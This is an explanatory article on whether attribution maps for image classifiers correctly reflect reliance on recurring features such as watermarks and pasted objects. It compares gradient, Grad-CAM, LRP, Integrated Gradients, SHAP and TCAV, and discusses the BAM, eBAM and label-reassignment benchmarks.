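# How well attribution maps reflect the importance of recurring features in image classifiers

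## Recurring features, attribution maps and ablation

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes such as "dog" and "cat". It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. An attribution map is an array of numbers, one per pixel or small region, meant to show how much each part of the picture contributed to a class score. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the picture, and many call it a saliency map.

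Developers use these maps to look for shortcuts. Large photo collections contain many recurring features, which are recognisable pieces of content, such as a logo, a date stamp or a particular object, that appear in many images. When a feature appears more often in one class than in another, a classifier can do well in training by responding to it and less to the object itself. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts a much-cited case from 2019, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier of horses and cars. They found a photographer's watermark highlighted on a map, saw that it was unevenly spread over the two classes, and credited the map with exposing the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

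A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular artefact, such as a watermark, can test this without an attribution map. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where only the cancer centre adds a timestamp to the corner of its images. A developer can check whether a cancer detector uses the timestamp by running it on the same images with and without the stamp and comparing the outputs. For almost every real dataset, though, nobody can list all such artefacts in advance, and maps are attractive because they might reveal the unexpected ones. They can do so only if high scores fall on important features, and the literature uses "important" for three different things.

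### Informativeness, reliance and map score

Clark and colleagues built a dataset from 4,800 photographs of dogs and 4,800 of cats, with a pale, translucent watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images.

Importance can mean informativeness: how much the feature tells about the class in the data, before anyone has trained a classifier. Among 100 dog images and 100 cat images, 80 dogs and 20 cats carry the mark. The mark is four times as likely on a dog as on a cat (a likelihood ratio of 4), and a marked image shows a dog with probability 80/100 = 0.8. Information theory turns this into a single number. With equal classes, the uncertainty about the class of an unseen image is 1 bit. After a check for the mark, the remaining uncertainty is

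$$H(0.8) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.722 \text{ bits},$$

so the mark carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the class. Absence counts just as much as presence here, since 80 of the 100 unmarked images show cats.

If the watermark instead appears on 50% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, its prevalence (the share of all images with the mark) is still 50%. But the likelihood ratio is 1, a marked image shows a dog with probability 0.5, and the mark carries 0 bits of information about the class. The information comes from the class frequency gap, the difference between the mark's frequencies in the two classes, so a feature can be very common without carrying any information.

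Importance can also mean reliance, or how much a particular trained classifier's outputs depend on the feature. Measuring reliance requires an intervention, not just a count of images. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing or replacing the feature, in the image or inside the network, and measuring how the output changes. Clark and colleagues intervened on whole test sets. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Networks trained on the 80/20 images scored 0.92 on new images with the same split, 0.79 on images with the 50/50 split, and 0.86 on images without any watermark. Networks trained on 50/50 images scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. This pattern is hard to explain unless the 80/20 networks were using the watermark.

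Ablation was easy in this case because the experimenters had pasted the mark themselves and still had the clean photographs. When a feature is part of the original photograph, experimenters have to choose what to replace it with. That choice can affect the result, and so can retraining the classifier after the removal.

A classifier can ignore an informative feature or rely on an uninformative one. Zhou and colleagues point out that a cancer detector might use only the medical signs, no matter how well the timestamp predicts cancer. To see how a classifier could rely on an uninformative feature, suppose that one pixel records the animal plus the brightness of the watermark, and a neighbouring pixel records only the brightness of the watermark. Subtracting the neighbour recovers the animal exactly, so the best classifier gives the neighbour a large negative weight, even though that pixel on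 its own has no relation to the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues note that the 50/50 watermark could act as one wherever it overlaps the animal.

Finally, people call the score on the map "importance". Attribution methods compute mathematical properties of the classifier's function, such as its sensitivity to tiny changes in a pixel, and Zhou and colleagues stress that interpreting such a property as "feature importance" needs its own justification. If the watermark gets a high score although the classifier's output hardly depends on it, the map contains a false positive. Clark and colleagues think people concluded too quickly in the horse-and-car case. They correctly observed a high map score and an uneven spread over the classes, and from these they inferred what the classifier had learned.

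### How the methods compute a map

Here $f(x)$ is the score for one class, such as "dog", $x_i$ is the value of one of a pixel's three colour channels, and $R_i$ is the number that the method assigns to $x_i$.

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives:

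$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore gives a rough estimate of an ablation's result and takes little compute.

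Both methods break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so both methods give $x$ a score of 0, although nothing else could have produced the rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black picture, to the actual image:

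$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so $x$ scores 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Others have since added more uniqueness proofs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes these proofs as support for the method but cautions that it still depends on assumptions, because each proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

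The baseline strongly affects the attributions that integrated gradients assigns to watermarks. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so its attribution is zero however strongly the class score depends on it. Gradient times input also assigns zero to any pixel whose stored value is 0. A black logo and a white logo with identical class frequencies can therefore get very different attributions from these two methods.

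Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels. Networks contain many units that output $\max(0, z)$, called ReLUs, and an ordinary backward pass lets the signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active for this image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the signal wherever it is itself negative. If $a^l$ is the input to a ReLU and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from above, the rule is

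$$R^{l} = \mathbb{1}[a^l > 0]\cdot \mathbb{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\cdot R^{l+1}.$$

Deconvolution, an earlier technique from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), blocks only negative signals. Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither technique computes a true gradient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method behind the horse-and-car map. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way to break a classifier's decision down into contributions of single pixels. It starts from the class score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, under a conservation rule that *What is relevant in a text document?* puts plainly: the relevance in every layer sums to the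 class score. In the common ε variant, each unit $j$ passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j})}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Another variant, αβ, weights positive and negative contributions differently. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the ε rule turns into gradient times input when the network is piecewise linear, the calculation includes the bias terms and ε shrinks to zero. For ordinary ReLU networks, then, agreement between the two maps is weak confirmation of either.

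Grad-CAM does not go back to the pixels at all. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, turns a picture into stacks of ever smaller grids, called feature maps, each of which registers where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over each one to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and add the maps up:

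$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU discards negative values, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes the result as a form of gradient times input, computed late in the network, with the gradient averaged over space before the multiplication.

The remaining methods change the image and measure the effect on the output. Occlusion, which also goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, amounts to ablation repeated across the whole image. It covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score drops. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) define the score of a square patch of $m$ by $m$ pixels as $(f(x) - f(x_{\text{covered}}))/m^2$, where $f$ is the class score, and average the patch scores where patches overlap.

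SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method starts from a baseline image, switches the features to their real values one after another, and records how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), $x_1$ and $x_2$ get ½ each. Integrated Gradients gives the full 1 to $x_1$ because the smaller value determines the output. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has far too many orders to try them all, so programs sample orders, switch whole patches at once, or use shortcuts such as Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between baseline and image.

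These methods differ in spatial resolution. Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP score every pixel, and their maps show edges and texture. Grad-CAM produces a 14-by-14 grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, with one cell for every 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-by-224 input, and then enlarges the grid into soft blobs. Occlusion and patch-based SHAP are as coarse as their patches. A pixel-level map can show the individual lines of a thin watermark across a dog's ear, but on a Grad-CAM map the mark and the ear share a cell and get nearly the same score. However, Grad-CAM distinguished better between classes in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison. Its map moved from one animal to the other when the class changed from "cat" to "dog", while Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution gave almost the same map for both.

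The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example of how much the two kinds of map can differ. A network classified a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound". The gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Nobody knows which parts of the photograph the network used, although the dog seems the right region to highlight.

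### One number per feature

To compare features, researchers boil the map down to a single number for each. They mark the set $F$ of pixels that the feature covers and average the scores there:

$$g_F = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} R_i.$$

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, then average $g_F$ over many images, excluding those the network misclassified, so that its mistakes do not count against the attribution method. The same calculation works on an image without the feature, for the region where the feature would have been. This is useful for the watermark, because its absence is also evidence.

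Before the averaging, researchers have to merge each colour pixel's three scores into one. The field has no agreed way to do this, so Arras and colleagues tried ten. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, and Clark and colleagues average the absolute values. Both methods discard the sign, so the merged score doesn't show whether a pixel is evidence for or against a class such as "dog".

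Attribution methods can also differ in scale, with one method's scores far larger than another's. Yang and Kim rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. Clark and colleagues divide the average attribution inside the watermark by the average over the whole image, so a ratio of 1 means the watermark gets no more than a typical pixel and 2 means it gets twice as much. Zhou and colleagues report the share of all attribution that falls inside the region, which equals Clark's ratio times the fraction of the image that the feature covers. The watermark in the running example covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, about 12%, so a ratio of 2 is a share of about 24%. A map that gives the watermark double weight therefore still puts about three quarters of its attribution elsewhere.

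Researchers disagree about whether this number should follow class frequency, and whether it does. Yang and Kim hold that changing how many classes contain a feature changes its relative importance to the classifier, so class frequency can be used to grade maps, and they built the BAM benchmark on this idea. Zhou and colleagues accept such a test only when the data force any accurate classifier to use the feature, since otherwise the classifier may be accurate without it. Clark and colleagues conclude from their watermark experiments that map scores depend mostly on how much a feature stands out in the image through brightness, contrast or sharp edges (its visual salience), and only marginally on class frequency.

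## The view that class frequency gives a yardstick for attribution maps

To grade an attribution map, a researcher needs to know which features the classifier really uses, and nobody knows this for a trained network. Yang and Kim therefore use relative importance instead of absolute importance. They do not know how much a dog pasted into an image matters to any one network, but they can train two networks so that the dog ought to matter more to the first than to the second. They then check whether an attribution method gives the dog a higher score in the first network.

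Yang and Kim first imagine pasting the same grey square onto every training image of every class. The square carries no information about the class and hides pixels that do, so a trained network should depend on it less than on the pixels it covers. The same should hold for a pasted dog, as long as the original images contained nothing like one. If a map scores the dog higher than the scenery it covers, that is a false positive. Highlighting the dog is more dangerous than highlighting the square, because people readily believe that a dog influenced the decision. Yang and Kim test only for false positives, not for low scores on features that matter.

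Other researchers at the time graded maps by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell. Yang and Kim object that this presupposes a single set of important features, although there may be several. The deletions also take a lot of computation, whereas Yang and Kim's benchmark only requires training a fixed number of networks once.

### The dataset and its classifiers

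To build the BAM dataset, Yang and Kim cut objects out of MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them at random positions into pictures from MiniPlaces, a collection of scenes. Each object measures between a third and a half of the scene image. The ten kinds of object include backpacks, birds and dogs, and the ten kinds of scene include bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields. Each pairing has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. Yang and Kim dropped scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so every such object in the dataset was pasted in.

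Every image has an object label and a scene label, so Yang and Kim could train two classifiers on the same pictures, one for each type of label. Both are ResNet50 networks, a common convolutional design, and started from weights trained on the photo collection ImageNet. Each object appears equally often in each scene, so the object carries 0 bits of information about the scene label. It carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the object label, which it determines completely. Yang and Kim then removed either the object or the scenery and measured accuracy again, against the 10% expected from guessing.

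| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The contrast between the object classifier and the scene classifier is the most solid part of BAM. The object classifier fails without the object, while the scene classifier does slightly better without it. Any method that gives the object about the same score in both networks has missed a very large difference in how much they rely on it.

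To get a finer scale, Yang and Kim also define a common feature as one that appears in all images of one or more classes, and its commonality, $k$, as the share of classes that have it. They trained ten more scene classifiers, one for each $k$ from 0.1 to 1.0, on sets of 10,000 images with a dog as the common feature. At $k = 0.1$, every image of a bamboo forest has a dog and no other image does. At $k = 0.3$, the dog might appear in all images of bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields, and at $k = 1.0$ it appears in every image. The classes without a dog have no pasted object, according to the Python Package Index (PyPI) documentation for the released software, *BAM*.

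As $k$ rises, a dog becomes less useful for identifying an image's class, even though the share of training images containing a dog rises from 10% to 100%. Yang and Kim therefore expect the networks to rely less on the dog, and they require a good attribution method to give it a lower score.

### Three comparisons between maps

BAM's metrics all compare values of $g_F$, a feature's average score on the map. Since the benchmark is about scores that are too high, Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions.

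The model contrast score (MCS) compares two networks on the same images. If $G_F(f)$ is the average of $g_F$ over the correctly classified images, then

$$\text{MCS} = G_F(f_1) - G_F(f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the network that should rely on the feature more. For the main comparison $f_1$ is the object classifier and $f_2$ the scene classifier. In the series over $k$, $f_2$ is always the network trained at $k = 1.0$. Yang and Kim subtract because a low score alone proves little: a useless method that gives every pixel 0 would look perfect on a dog that all classes share. Its contrast score is 0 − 0 = 0, which is a poor mark.

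The input dependence rate (IDR) needs only the scene classifier $f_s$. It compares an image with the object, $x_+$, and the same scene without it, $x_-$:

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[g_F(f_s, x_+) < g_F(f_s, x_-)\big].$$

If a map assigns 0.2 to a dog and, after the dog is removed, 0.3 to the bamboo that was behind it, the pair counts as a success. Randomly chosen regions meet this criterion about half the time. Yang and Kim interpret 1 − IDR as a false positive rate.

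They justify the test by showing that accuracy rises from 94.0% to 95.5% when the objects are removed, and that confidence rises on the large majority of correctly classified images. The objects therefore hurt the scene classifier on balance, but they can still affect its output. An object may lower the correct class score merely by hiding useful scenery, or it may resemble something from another scene, in which case the output does depend on the object's own pixels. Discarding negative attributions makes the test fairer, because if absolute values are kept, as Clark and colleagues do, a high score on such an object is not necessarily a mistake.

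The input independence rate (IIR) works for any network and any image, without the BAM dataset. Yang and Kim take a scene $x$, add a patch $\delta$ that starts out as a picture of a dog, and adjust the patch by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2 - \eta\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + \mathcal{R}.$$

Here $f$ stands for the network's scores for all classes together. The first term keeps these scores as they were before the patch, the second rules out the trivial solution of having no patch, and $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the pixel values valid and the changes inside the patch. The pixels may move only a small distance from the original dog, so the result still looks like one. In one example the class scores changed by 0.2 in total length, against an original length of 31.9. The metric is the share of images on which the score of the region hardly moves:

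$$\text{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g_F(f, x+\delta) - g_F(f, x)|}{g_F(f, x)} < t\right].$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10% because they could see larger changes clearly on some of the maps. They concede that the right threshold depends on the application and on who looks at the maps.

Training on images that all contain objects makes the scene classifier insensitive to them, so the object's score should be low. The insensitivity to the patch has a different source, because the patch is fitted to a network that has finished training, and the region's score should stay where it was.

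Yang and Kim describe the patch as having no function, but the way it is constructed doesn't fully support that claim. An ordinary dog would presumably change the class scores somewhat, since otherwise there would be no need to optimise it. The optimiser searches for pixel values that cancel this change. If the class scores stay the same only for those values, the network does depend on them, and a raised attribution in the region may be partly correct. The independence rate is therefore weaker evidence of false positives than the contrast between the object and scene classifiers.

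### Grad-CAM, TCAV and the other methods

Yang and Kim tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, along with a few combinations. They also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and other colleagues had introduced in 2018. TCAV finds a direction in a network's internal activations that separates pictures with some concept, such as "dog", from pictures without it, and measures how a class score responds to movement in that direction. It produces one number between 0 and 1 for a concept across many images, rather than a map.

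For the dog, Yang and Kim used 100 scenes with a pasted dog and 100 scenes with nothing pasted in. They computed a score at each block of the ResNet50 and at its output layer, threw out layers whose scores failed a significance test at the 0.01 level, and averaged the rest. Because the negative examples had no pasted object, the direction might represent "something pasted here" as well as "dog". Negatives with pasted backpacks and birds would have separated the two.

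TCAV scored highest on the contrast between the object and scene classifiers, with Grad-CAM a close second. SmoothGrad was third, ahead of the plain gradient that it averages. The ranking stayed the same when Yang and Kim varied the size and location of the objects.

In the series over $k$, TCAV and Grad-CAM again differed from the other methods. Their scores for the dog closely followed how much accuracy the networks lost when Yang and Kim removed the dog. The other methods changed much less. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, and the outline of the dog stayed visible on its maps whether one class or all ten had the dog.

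Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the fewest false positives, as measured by the dependence rate. TCAV could not be included because it does not score single images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were also the exceptions on the independence rate, where most of the other methods gave the fitted dog patch a much higher score on over 80% of the images, even though the class scores had barely changed. Yang and Kim suspect that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did this because they multiply by pixel values, which a conspicuous patch changes directly.

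The plain gradient did well on two metrics and poorly on the contrast score. It needs almost no computation, and a developer who wants to avoid false alarms in a single network could choose it, but Grad-CAM would be better for seeing that two networks differ. Yang and Kim therefore advise choosing a method by the metric that matters for the application.

### Does the dog matter less as k rises?

The finer part of the yardstick depends on the claim that a dog shared by more classes matters less. Probability gives this some support. With ten equally common scenes, each has a probability of 0.1 before anyone looks at the picture. If $10k$ of the classes always have a dog and the rest never do, then a picture with a dog belongs to each of those classes with probability

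$$P(\text{bamboo forest} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1}{10k}.$$

The dog's presence therefore makes the bamboo forest class certain at $k = 0.1$, raises its probability to 0.5 at $k = 0.2$, and leaves it at 0.1 at $k = 1.0$. Yang and Kim have this steady decline in mind.

But the absence of a dog is informative too. At $k = 0.9$ only one class has no dog, so a picture without one identifies its class as surely as a picture with one does at $k = 0.1$. The total information that the dog carries about the class, averaged over pictures with and without it, is

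$$I(k) = -k\log_2 k - (1-k)\log_2(1-k).$$

The class fully determines whether the picture has a dog, so there is no further term to subtract. The total rises from 0.47 bits at $k = 0.1$ to 1 bit at $k = 0.5$ and then falls symmetrically to 0, so by this measure a dog that appears in eight classes is as informative as one that appears in two.

Yang and Kim checked their expectation on one randomly chosen class, bamboo forest, which has the dog at every $k$. They measured each network's accuracy on bamboo forest images with the dog and after its removal. The table shows these accuracies beside the two calculations, with the difference in percentage points in the last column.

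| $k$ | Probability of bamboo forest given a dog | Total information (bits) | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
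| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim conclude that the drop generally decreases as $k$ increases. This is true of the series as a whole, but most of the decrease occurs between $k = 0.6$ and $k = 0.7$. Up to $k = 0.6$, the drop ranges from 14 to 21 points and averages about 18. A straight line through the first six values falls by less than one point per additional class. From $k = 0.7$, the drop is practically zero.

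Some of the variation is surely noise. Yang and Kim trained only one network for each $k$. If they held out a tenth of each set for testing, as they did with the main dataset, each accuracy is based on about 100 bamboo forest images, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring networks means little. But chance is unlikely to explain why six networks in a row show a large drop and the next four show none.

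Neither calculation predicts the step between $k = 0.6$ and $0.7$, where the drop vanished. The probability given a dog hardly changes over that range. It falls most between $k = 0.1$ and $0.2$, from 1 to 0.5, but the drop grew slightly there. Total information is the same at $k = 0.2$ and $0.8$, although the drops are 21 and 0.

Every bamboo forest in the training data has a dog, so at any $k$ below 1, a classifier that made full use of the dog would never label a dogless picture a bamboo forest, and its accuracy without the dog would be 0. The actual networks still recognised at least 75% of the dogless forests. They must have relied mostly on the scenery, which fits the objection of Zhou and colleagues that a scene classifier is free to ignore the dog.

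The step may occur because it matters which classes have the dog, not only how many. Suppose the networks tend to confuse bamboo forests with one other leafy scene. While that scene has no dog, the dog helps to distinguish the two, and a bamboo forest without its dog may be misclassified. Once the other scene also has a dog, removing the dog from a bamboo forest no longer makes it look more like that scene. If the other scene received its dog at $k = 0.7$, the drop in accuracy would disappear at that point. The published accuracies cannot confirm this, but researchers could test it by adding the dog to the classes in a different order.

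The step also changes what the good results of Grad-CAM and TCAV mean. Yang and Kim correlated each method's contrast scores with the drops, and these two methods had the highest values. A hypothetical method whose score fell by the same amount with every additional class would reach a correlation of 0.87 with the drops in the table. One that gave only two scores, a high one up to $k = 0.6$ and a low one from 0.7, would reach 0.97. A method's scores therefore have to show the same step to match the drops closely. The results support Grad-CAM and TCAV as indicators of reliance, at least for this dog. They are weaker support for $k$ as a yardstick, because only the accuracy check could show which networks were using the dog.

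All of this is based on one object and one class. The object may also be unusually easy for the networks, since they were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains more than a hundred breeds of dog.

### A larger replication and the problem of scale

In 2020 another team, Li, Shi and colleagues, extended BAM into a dataset called eBAM. They thought ten objects and ten scenes were too few to support general conclusions, so they started from all 80 object classes of MSCOCO and 100 scenes of MiniPlaces. They published the conference version of their study in 2021 as *An Experimental Study of Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*.

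Many of the cut-out objects were unrecognisable scraps, so the team placed each one on a black background and kept it only if an object detector gave it the correct label with more than 50% confidence. The team also discarded scenes in which the detector found an object, and object classes with fewer than 500 examples. That left 53 objects and 100 scenes, with about 2.65 million training images and 379,000 for evaluation. The team trained object and scene classifiers of two designs on these images, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. The published comparison covers the dependence rate and the contrast between object and scene classifiers, but not the series over $k$, so it neither confirms nor refutes the step.

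The team's main objection to the contrast score is that rescaling every map to the range from 0 to 1 does not make the methods comparable. A gradient map may have a few very bright pixels and a low average, while Grad-CAM fills whole regions with high values. A method with larger scores can therefore produce a larger difference without being any better at telling the networks apart.

The results for ResNet50 show how large this effect is. The table includes contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP), which passes evidence for a class back to an intermediate layer. The "Factor" column gives the object's score in the object classifier divided by its score in the scene classifier.

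| Method | Object score, scene classifier | Object score, object classifier | Contrast score | Factor | Contrast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.310 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.301 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.261 | 0.754 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 0.205 |
| CEBP | 0.025 | 0.293 | 0.268 | 11.7 | 0.653 |

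Grad-CAM has by far the highest contrast score, almost seven times that of the plain gradient. Much of this lead comes from the size of Grad-CAM's scores, since the object's score rises only 2.9-fold from one network to the other with Grad-CAM, compared with 4.7-fold with the gradient.

In place of the difference, the team proposed a model contrast ratio (MCR). It uses $s_F(f, x)$, the share of all attribution in the image that falls on the object, and averages the change in that share over the $N$ correctly classified images:

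$$\text{MCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \big(s_F(f_o, x) - s_F(f_s, x)\big),$$

with $f_o$ for the object classifier and $f_s$ for the scene classifier. Multiplying a whole map by ten leaves the shares unchanged. As the last column of the table shows, CEBP moves into first place on ResNet50 and Grad-CAM drops from first to last. On VGG16 Grad-CAM keeps second place with 0.693, behind CEBP with 0.774.

The ratio is biased against coarse maps. Grad-CAM's map is a 7 by 7 grid on ResNet50 and a 14 by 14 grid on VGG16, and on the coarser grid more of the attribution spills over the edge of the object. The team blames this spillover for the low ResNet50 result. A blurred map can correctly show which object the network relied on and still score lower because its outline is imprecise, so the ratio measures sharpness as well as reliance.

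The scale objection also weakens one of Yang and Kim's arguments about $k$. They noted that the scores of most methods changed much less than those of Grad-CAM and TCAV, but if a method's scores are small, they can only change by small amounts. The objection doesn't apply to their correlations, which don't depend on the scale of the scores.

The two studies define the dependence rate in opposite ways. Yang and Kim count the images on which the object gets a lower score than the scenery it covers, so a high rate is good. The eBAM team counts those on which the object gets a higher score, so a low rate is good. The eBAM result of 0.005 for the plain gradient on ResNet50 means that the gradient wrongly gave the object the higher score on 0.5% of the images. The same number would be a very poor result under Yang and Kim's definition.

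By this measure, the plain gradient was again the best method, with false positives on 0.5% of the images for ResNet50 and 0.6% for VGG16. Grad-CAM, which had been about as good on BAM, did worse here, with 9.0% and 19.6%. Guided Backpropagation had false positives on 20.1% of the images for ResNet50 but only 2.7% for VGG16, where it came second. CEBP, which had done best on the contrast ratio, had the most false positives on both networks, with 20.3% and 28.3%. All the methods did better than the 50% expected from random scores.

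So the ranking depends on the metric, the dataset and the network. The eBAM team also saw it change with the training settings of a single network design, and doubted that rankings from either benchmark would carry over to other data. Yang and Kim had claimed only that a method that fails on pasted dogs will probably fail on harder cases too, and that a good result guarantees nothing on natural photographs. Guided Backpropagation's lack of response to $k$ is therefore still a warning, but the exact order of the better methods is of little use to a developer.

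Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. They evaluated methods on convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, and the only release of the BAM software on PyPI, version 0.1, was built for Python 2. That release includes the scene classifiers for all ten values of $k$, but its test images for them show dogs in bedrooms, while the published accuracies are for bamboo forests. To evaluate a new method on these classifiers, a researcher would first have to remove the dogs from the images and measure how much each classifier had relied on them.

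## The view that the classifier must first be forced to use the feature

A classifier can reach high accuracy without using a feature that almost always accompanies a class. In Zhou and colleagues' cancer detector example, a map that gives the timestamp a low score is wrong if the network uses the timestamp, but right if it uses only the medical signs. The class frequency gap is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which map is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore change the dataset until no classifier can reach high accuracy without the feature.

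Zhou and colleagues object to BAM mainly where the pasted objects are correlated with the scene label, as in the series over $k$, because the scenery alone already determines that label. They found the same weakness in a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, in which dogs and birds stood in front of backgrounds that matched their class perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues said that a correct map should highlight only the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on those images was accurate on the background alone, the animal alone and both together.

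Zhou and colleagues are also not satisfied with removing the object and measuring accuracy again, because a network may fail on the altered pictures simply because they are unlike its training images. Cutting and pasting also leaves an outline. The scenery around a pasted dog has a dog-shaped edge, so even pixels outside the dog can show that it is there.

These objections apply to some parts of BAM more than others. In the main dataset, the scenery carries no information about the object label, so the accurate object classifier must be using the object. This half of BAM meets the standard that Zhou and colleagues set, and only the series over $k$ falls short.

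### Label reassignment

The method has two steps. In a dataset with two classes, Zhou and colleagues first let each image keep its label with probability $r$ and give it the opposite label otherwise. Take 1,000 photographs each of two similar seabirds, the common tern and Forster's tern, and let $r = 0.8$. About 800 of the common terns keep their label and about 200 now count as Forster's terns, and the other species changes in the same way. Because the flips are random, nothing in a photograph shows whether its label changed. A classifier that recognises the species without error therefore agrees with the new labels only 80% of the time. At $r = 0.2$ it would do best to name the wrong species every time, which again gives 80%. From the original content alone, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

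$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r).$$

The second step adds an artefact that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image now labelled as a common tern and on no others. The watermark predicts the new labels perfectly, so 100% accuracy is possible again. Any classifier with an expected accuracy above $p^*$ must be using the watermark, whatever its design or training. With more than two classes, a matrix gives the probability that an image of one class gets the label of another, and its largest entry replaces $p^*$.

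The artefact need not separate the classes perfectly. If $r = 0.5$ and the watermark appears on 80% of one class and 20% of the other, a network can reach at most 50% accuracy from the photographs alone and 80% with the watermark. A network that reaches 70% must therefore be using the watermark.

On a finite test set, a classifier that ignores the watermark can also exceed the limit by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound this probability with the binomial distribution. For $r = 0.8$ and 200 test images, such a classifier scores 82% or more about a quarter of the time, but 95% or more only about once in a billion tries. An accuracy just above the limit is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the watermark.

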